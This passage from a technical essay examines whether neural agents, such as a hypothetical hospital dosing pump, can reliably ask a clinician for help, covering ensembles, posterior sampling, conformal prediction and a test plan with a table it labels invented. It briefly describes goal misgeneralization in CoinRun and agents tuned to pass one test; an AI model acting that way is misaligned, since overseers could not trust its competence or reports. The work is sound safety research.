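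This is good evidence that ensembles can find uncertain cases among patients like those in the records, but not that they keep rule B. Reweighting 50,000 records without a case of kidney failure never produces one, so the bootstrap, like the ensemble, has no data on such patients. The proof also implies that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. But with weights of 70 and 30 percent on rules A and B, the uncertainty about a patient with failing kidneys is 0.61 nats, and it stays there however many records without kidney failure the hospital adds. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the data determine the parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both of their assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

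### Sampling the posterior directly

If trained ensembles are unreliable, the hospital could try to sample from the posterior itself. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does this by simulating a particle that slides across a landscape whose shape depends on the posterior. Given enough time, the positions it visits are samples from the true posterior. Versions that need less computation use small batches of data at each step, which biases the samples.

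In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the full method on 512 specialized processors. A single sample could require tens of thousands of passes through the training data. On ordinary test data, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave better results than standard training or a deep ensemble. The ensemble's predictions differed from the sampled posterior's, but they were closer to it than the predictions from standard variational inference were.

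They also checked whether separate runs made the same predictions. By a standard diagnostic, the runs agreed well on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities for a set of small images and 98 percent for film reviews. Those were ordinary test inputs, so the check doesn't show that the runs covered the alternatives for unusual ones. Using more starting points may not help. In one example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining runs from ten starting points did not help explore different regions of the posterior.

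The sampled networks did surprisingly badly when the test images differed from the training images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues examined why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary images, but on heavily pixelated images it was right only 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the single network.

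Their explanation is the same as the one for the creatinine weight. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the network multiplies their weights by zero and the data never affect them. In each sampled network, those weights are therefore random draws from the prior. If noise makes the corners bright, the random weights disturb the prediction. Standard training with weight decay pushes the same weights toward zero, so the trained network ignores the corners. Any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two readings that always rise together, has a similar effect.

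These experiments measured accuracy, but an agent that can ask for help also needs to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Random weights on creatinine make the sampled networks disagree about a patient with failing kidneys, which would prompt the agent to ask. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also found in their sampling experiments that Bayesian networks detected inputs unlike the training data well. The single trained network is more accurate on the corrupted images because it ignores the unfamiliar part of the input, but ignoring high creatinine could kill a patient.

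Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps the weights small in directions in which the training data don't vary, and this improved accuracy on shifted data. For the pump, such a prior would make nearly every sampled network ignore creatinine, removing the disagreement the agent needs. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) proposed a prior better suited to deciding when to ask. It depends on the new inputs as well as the training data, and it raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. Their method simulates shifts by drawing small samples from the training data, so its success with kidney failure would depend on how well it extrapolates from milder differences between patients.

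### How many samples a disaster twin requires

Even perfect posterior samples can miss a rare hypothesis. The pessimistic agent's safety proof needs the disaster twin, the hypothesis that agrees with the truth until some harmful event and then predicts zero reward. If the twin has posterior weight $w$, then $m$ independent samples include it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-w)^m$$

With $w$ = 0.001, about 3,000 samples give a 95 percent chance of including the twin, whereas five samples give a 0.5 percent chance. If there are a hundred kinds of harm, each with its own twin of that weight, about 7,600 samples give a 95 percent chance of including every twin.

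For a network with 10⁸ weights of 16 bits each, 3,000 copies take up 600 gigabytes, which a hospital could store, but producing them is harder. If each independent sample takes 10,000 passes through the records and an ordinary training run takes 100, the samples require as much computation as 300,000 training runs. The twin in the earlier example had a weight of 10⁻⁹, which would require three billion samples and 600 petabytes of storage.

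A five-member ensemble is even less likely than five posterior samples to contain the twin, because gradient training favours networks that are simpler than the twin and fit the records just as well.

Training more members does not necessarily help either if the runs are correlated, as Hubinger argued. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the training procedure never finds rule B, and a 10 percent chance that it finds rule B in one run out of a hundred on average. The average chance per run is one in a thousand, the same as in the sampling example. But 3,000 runs have only a 10 percent chance of finding rule B, because they share the procedure's bias.

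The hospital can avoid the search by building the twin itself. It copies the trained network, adds a detector for a harmful event, and makes the copy predict zero reward after that event. The copy fits the records as well as the original until the event happens. An agent that plans for the worst case among the ensemble's members would therefore have to take it into account. But the hospital must name each harm in advance, which the original theorem did not require.

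### Making the members differ

Randomized prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, give each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of this network and a trainable one, which is trained until the sum fits the records. In the two-number example, suppose each fixed network has a random weight on creatinine with a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the records doesn't offset this weight, and weight decay doesn't shrink it because it isn't trainable. If weight decay takes the trainable weight on creatinine to zero, the ensemble's variance for the new patient is 4, the Bayesian value.

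This works because the hospital explicitly put the prior into the ensemble. Young notes that earlier work had shown that ensemble members become posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. The hospital still has to choose the scale of the random functions. Five members are often enough to show a wide spread of predictions, but far too few to represent a twin with a weight of 0.001.

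Another approach is to require the members to agree with the records during training, but also reward them for giving different answers on other inputs, such as patient histories to which the hospital has added high creatinine. One member might then halve the dose. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a method for increasing diversity when developers adapt large pre-trained models. However, Dern and colleagues cite several experiments in which classic ways of increasing diversity made deep ensembles worse. This reward also makes the members differ only on the kinds of input that the hospital thought to include.

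Epistemic neural networks reduce the compute needed for an ensemble with many members. A single network takes a random number as an extra input, and different values of that number produce different predictions. Often only a small added part of the network depends on the random number, so the hospital could draw 3,000 values for each patient with little extra compute. But the draws are useful only if the network has learned the right distribution, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that one draw in a thousand behaves like the twin.

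### Training on synthetic environments

Kosoy's proposal to train on synthetic environments is more ambitious. Developers would draw many environments from a known prior and train the network in them, instead of training it on the hospital's records and trying to recover a posterior afterwards. In each environment, the network would either predict what happens next or ask. For the pump, each environment could be a simulated ward with its own clinician, so the network's mistakes in training would harm nobody. The network would learn to predict any clinician from a short record of her decisions.

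She sketched a reward for this. If the network gives action $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the simulated clinician's true probability is $q_i$, a prediction earns

$$1-(1-\delta)\,\max_i \frac{p_i+\epsilon}{q_i+\epsilon}$$

and asking earns zero. With $\delta$ = 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A network that is certain of the full rate when the clinician would halve it loses 89.9. Predicting the full rate with certainty therefore pays only if the network is right about 99.9 percent of the time. If it gives rule A a 70 percent chance and rule B a 30 percent chance, its best choice is to ask. Kosoy cautioned that this particular reward was probably not quite right, but thought that something similar might work.

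Prior-fitted networks are trained in much the same way, though usually without the option of asking. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables generated by random cause-and-effect models. Given the labelled rows of a real table and a new row, it predicts the missing label without further training. On small tables, it competes with strong conventional methods. This is some evidence against Hubinger's doubt that training on synthetic data could produce a useful predictor, although predicting a missing label is much easier than running a ward.

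Networks of this kind usually train on the log-loss, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the Bayesian mixture under the prior. The network can therefore approximate a mixture over a huge number of hypotheses without listing them. But the number of training examples, rather than the number of ensemble members, now limits which hypotheses are covered. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 10⁻⁹, a training set of ten million synthetic wards has only about a 1 percent chance of including a ward generated from it.

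Using disagreement among such networks to decide when to ask causes a more serious failure. Young proved that if training succeeds, the disagreement goes to zero even when the real uncertainty doesn't. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip determines the labels for one kind of input, but each task's training data cover only another kind, which carries no information about the coin. The best prediction for the first kind is an even chance for each label, and every network learns to predict that. In an experiment with eight-member ensembles and slightly noisy labels, the true uncertainty stayed at 0.3681 nats, while the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

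Suppose half of the simulated clinicians follow rule A and half follow rule B, and the training records include no patients with failing kidneys. For such a patient, every trained network gives the full rate and the halved rate a 50 percent probability each. Because the networks all give the same probabilities, an imitator that uses them as its models takes each action half the time and never asks, whereas one that kept rules A and B as separate models would ask. If one patient in a hundred has failing kidneys, the imitator that never asks makes about 5,000 wrong decisions in a million.

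Kosoy's reward avoids this failure because it uses the clinician's true probabilities, which are known in a simulation. If she chooses between the rates by flipping a coin, a prediction of 50 percent for each gets a reward of 0.1. If she follows either rule consistently, the same prediction gets a reward of −44.9. Well-trained networks would therefore all predict when the data show that she flips a coin, and all ask when the data leave her rule uncertain.

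Hubinger objected that nobody could be sure the trained network had learned to pursue the reward. Kosoy answered that developers could measure the network's performance in training and compare it with the best possible performance. For example, if the network gets through 300 simulated lifetimes without a serious error, developers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent per lifetime. If each lifetime contains a million decisions, this test requires simulating 300 million decisions, which is feasible.

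This failure rate is an average over wards drawn from the prior, so the realizability question now applies to that prior. If the real ward has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, limiting its failure rate to 1 percent would require an average failure rate of 10⁻⁸. Confirming that average would take about 300 million error-free lifetimes. If no simulated clinician changes the dose because of creatinine, the network can learn rule A's behaviour and never make a query about failing kidneys, however well it does in training.

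Kosoy suggested generating the synthetic environments with either simple programs with limited computing power or neural networks with random weights. Neither is likely to produce many wards that resemble those in a hospital. Hubinger expected that developers would have to train the network further on real data, and that this would outweigh whatever it had learned from the synthetic environments. A simulator written by doctors would give realistic wards more weight but might leave out illnesses they didn't think of. The hospital can at least inspect such a prior before any patient is at risk, by drawing 10,000 simulated wards and counting those in which a patient's kidneys fail and the clinician halves the dose.

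## Testing a neural agent that asks for help

No theorem yet covers the kind of network the hospital would build for the pump, so the hospital has to test whether the network asks the clinician for help when it should. Researchers have run such tests on game-playing agents, robots and language models, often using a trained network or a program as the mentor.

### Asking too late

Cohen and colleagues describe two of several early experiments with imitators that could hand control back to a demonstrator. Menda and colleagues (2019) trained an ensemble of imitators and let the demonstrator act whenever the members disagreed too much or the imitator's action was too far from the demonstrator's. This made the imitator more robust but required many queries. Hoque and colleagues (2021) observed that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than the same number spread out.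 Their imitator starts asking when its estimated error passes one threshold and stops only when the error falls below a lower one, so it asks more questions but interrupts less often. Unlike the treatment of a patient, both experiments used environments that restart after a failure.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested asking for help in a situation unlike the training data. They used CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed too much uncertainty by one of five measures, such as the highest probability it gave to any action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

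With all five measures, the agent got the coin more often than an agent that never asked. But it rarely asked when it met the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after running past it, much as a pump with the same fault would call the clinician after giving the dose. An agent that asked equally often at random moments did significantly better, probably because it asked more of its questions before the mistake.

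Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and treats distance from that point as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. It plays the same role as the distance check in the guarantee Plaut and colleagues proved. At best, it did as well as asking for help at random.

To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking directly on the test levels. The hospital could not do this with patients it has not yet met. The first rule took the screen as input. It asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the original agent's internal features as input, and asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. They suggest that the agent's features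 don't represent the coin. If the pump's network has learned to ignore creatinine, no measure of uncertainty that depends only on its features will react to a patient with failing kidneys.

The pattern seen in CoinRun also appears in other environments. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At test time, each agent faced tasks unlike those in training, with a mentor it had never worked with. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for using the mentor's time, combined over a range of penalty sizes. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures based on action probabilities did better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. A rule trained on the test tasks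 did much better than the best practical method in ten environments, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Danesh and colleagues also found a way to tune a threshold without seeing the test tasks. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks, let the original agent act as its mentor, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. The hospital could do the same with a weak copy of the pump's network trained on a small part of the records. However, they left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent, and all their mentors were simulated.

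A warning signal can also work well in one test and poorly in another. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of a robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the robot's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. They scored each signal on how well it ranked the moments just before a failure above other moments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One signal, disagreement among the actions the robot's network chose for slightly altered copies of the same image, scored 0.496. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations scored 0.972, but it was tested on the same tasks and starting positions it had trained on. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the classifier's score fell to 0.689. With a threshold based on normal runs, it also gave about three false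 warnings in each normal run.

### A guarantee that needs no correct model

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds however wrong the network is, and whether or not its class contains the truth. The hospital needs $N$ calibration cases that it did not use for training, each with the clinician's dose. For an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, the procedure is:

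1. For each calibration case, compute the score $s_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the network gives to the clinician's dose $y_i$.
2. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$.
3. For a new patient, put every dose with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$ into the set.
4. If the set contains exactly one dose, give it. Otherwise, ask the clinician.

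Suppose there are nine calibration cases and $\epsilon$ is 20 percent. The network gave the clinician's doses probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Here $k$ is 8, the eighth smallest score is 0.65, and the set includes every dose with a probability of at least 0.35. If the network gives a new patient's three possible doses probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the set contains two doses and the pump asks. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the set contains one dose and the pump acts.

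If the new case is like the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the clinician's dose. The pump can give a wrong dose without asking only if the set misses her dose, so it gives a wrong dose without asking in at most 20 percent of cases.

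Exchangeability replaces realizability as the assumption. It means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, which is true when all of them are drawn independently from a single population. It doesn't hold for a patient with failing kidneys if the population that supplied the calibration cases included nobody like that. A network that has learned rule A assigns a probability near one to the full dose for such a patient, so the set contains only that dose and the pump delivers it.

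The guarantee is also an average over patients. If one patient in a hundred has failing kidneys, a 1 percent error rate allows the pump to be wrong about all of them. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/(N+1)$, $k$ exceeds $N$ and the set has to include every dose, so an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per decision requires at least 999,999 calibration cases.

### Robots that ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure with language models that plan a robot's actions. The model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and the robot asks a person for help unless the conformal set contains exactly one step. For instance, if a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one.

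A robot's earlier steps affect its later ones, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one case and score it by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They typically calibrated on 400 examples. They aimed for a stricter error rate than they needed, because an unlucky calibration sample can give a bad threshold. By their formula, being 99 percent sure of an error rate of at most 15 percent requires calibrating for a rate of about 11 percent.

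In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot planned correctly in 76 percent of trials and asked for help at 58 percent of steps. A comparison method that added options until their raw probabilities reached a fixed total asked for help at 72 percent of steps to achieve the same success rate. A robot that never asked planned correctly in 41 percent of trials. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 percent, the researchers swapped their language model for GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward certain answer letters. Planning success stayed at 87 percent, so the guarantee held for both models, but the share of cases in which the robot asked for help rose from 67 percent with the better model to 86 percent with GPT-3.5.

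For the pump, each case would be a patient. With records from about 174 patients, the smallest error rate the hospital could calibrate for is 1/175, or 0.57 percent of patients. Of the roughly 3,500 patients the pump will treat, about 20 could get at least one wrong dose without the pump asking for help first. Ren and colleagues' trials drew their test cases from the same kinds of scenario as the calibration cases, so they don't show what the robot would do in an unfamiliar one.

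Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tested this in *CoFineLLM*. They trained a small language model to plan missions in a grid world, with a penalty for including unnecessary options in its sets. At a target of 95 percent, this cut the share of steps at which the model asked a question from 12.7 to 9.7 percent, and 98.7 percent of missions still succeeded. They then used the same threshold in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls and boxes. Over 80 missions, 98.1 percent succeeded, with questions at 6 percent of steps. This is encouraging, but the four kinds of mission were the same as before, and the theorem did not guarantee the result.

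### When calibration stops matching

Coverage can fall sharply even if the patients don't change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight language models under one setting and ran them under another, varying the number of bits used to store the weights and the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90 percent, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9 percent, and the worst result was 50.8 percent. On other data sets, coverage sometimes fell only slightly or even rose.

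For example, suppose the pump's threshold is 0.25 and the network gives three doses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The set contains two doses, so the pump asks for help. If an engineer halves the temperature, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The set then contains only one dose, so the pump acts without asking. The hospital must therefore calibrate the network with the same settings it will use in operation. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating in each setting and using whichever threshold gives the largest sets.

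Some researchers try to prepare for changed conditions by altering the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes observing a quantity such as traffic density and calibrating on synthetic data generated for its current value, with an allowance for errors in the generator. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data of a detector that predicts when a robot will fail. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. For one real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. The improved detector beat that baseline in the other three tests. An auditor should always include such trivial baselines.

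### A test plan for the pump

These experiments did not compare the same asking agent at several network widths, so they can't show whether extra capacity makes an agent safer. The hospital can test this in a simulated ward where it knows the right dose for every patient.

1. **Write down the truth.** Program the patients' responses and an artificial clinician's rule. Include ten hazards, such as failing kidneys, a dangerous pair of drugs and a stuck sensor.
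2. **Add misspecification in steps.** Start with a clinician whose rule even the smallest network can represent exactly. Then let 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent of her decisions follow a rule too complicated for the smaller networks. In a separate series, let the same shares depend on something the network never sees, such as how pale the patient looks. More width can fix only the first kind.
3. **Vary the width.** Train the same agent with 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 units per layer, on the same records and with ten random seeds each.
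4. **Hold out hazards.** Remove five of the ten from the training and calibration records. The engineers who build the agent and set its threshold should not know which five.
5. **Train a reference network.** At each width, train another network on plentiful records of all ten hazards. Its remaining errors show what a network of that size can learn when the data are good.
6. **Run the agents.** Let each agent's doses affect what happens next. At every decision, record whether its proposed dose was wrong, how much the ensemble disagreed and whether the agent asked. Run two more agents for comparison, one that never asks and one that asks equally often at random.

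The most important result is the rate of unasked errors, meaning the share of decisions on held-out hazards at which the agent gives a wrong dose without asking. The auditor should compare widths at the same rate of questions on routine patients, such as 1 percent, because an agent can avoid unasked errors by asking about everything. The following results are invented:

| Units per layer | Reference network's errors on the held-out hazards | Unasked errors if the capacity argument is right | Unasked errors if it is wrong |
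|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8% | 30% | 30% |
| 256 | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| 1,024 | 0.5% | 2% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 35% |

The reference network's errors fall as it gets wider, so wider networks can represent the right doses, and training can find them when the records include the hazards. If the errors the agent makes without asking for help also fall toward zero, the result supports the capacity argument. If they level off above zero or rise, the result refutes the argument for this way of building the agent, because a near-correct model exists but the agent neither found it nor asked for help when it should have.

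The other measurements help explain a bad result. If disagreement on the held-out hazards shrinks as the networks grow, the ensemble members are making the same mistake, as the theory of very wide ensembles predicts. If disagreement stays high but the agent doesn't ask, the threshold is the problem. If unasked errors fall only for the five hazards that stayed in the records, the improvement depends on coverage. And if the reference network's errors don't fall, the larger networks don't yet have an advantage in the test, so it can't settle the question.

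The auditor should report the error on each held-out hazard separately, since an agent that handles four out of five hazards perfectly and always misses the other has an average error of only 20 percent.

### How many trials the hospital needs

If an agent fails with probability $p$ at each decision, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The hospital can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any $p$ for which this is below 0.05. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, the bound is

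$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, the hospital therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Even at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶, the pump would probably fail at least once in its million decisions. Reducing the chance of any failure to 1 percent requires a rate of about 10⁻⁸, and showing that rate would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

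Decisions about the same patient are not independent. Three million decisions cover one day each for about 10,400 patients. With no failures, the auditor can conclude that the pump would harm fewer than about 0.03 percent of similar patients, or about one of the 3,500 it will treat. This bound holds even if failures cluster, as long as the patients are independent.

Before deployment, the hospital could collect three million real decisions by connecting the network to its hundred pumps for 104 days. Clinicians would set every dose and the network would only record what it would have done, so it would put no patient at risk. But the test would include only conditions that result from the clinicians' doses, so the hospital would also need simulations in which the network's mistakes have consequences.

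Rare hazards need separate tests. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 decisions appears only about 300 times in three million, so a clean record shows only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 percent of such cases. A simulator can produce those 300 cases directly. If ten such hazards together may add at most 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, the agent must fail on fewer than 0.1 percent of the cases of each. Showing this takes 3,000 clean trials per hazard, or 5,300 to be 95 percent confident about all ten at once. The resulting 53,000 trials are far fewer than three million, but they cover only hazards that the hospital has thought of and whose frequency it knows.

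All these bounds apply to one fixed agent. If the auditor finds a failure and the engineers retrain the network or change its threshold, the auditor has to restart the count from zero with new cases, because an agent adjusted to pass a particular test may do well only on that test.
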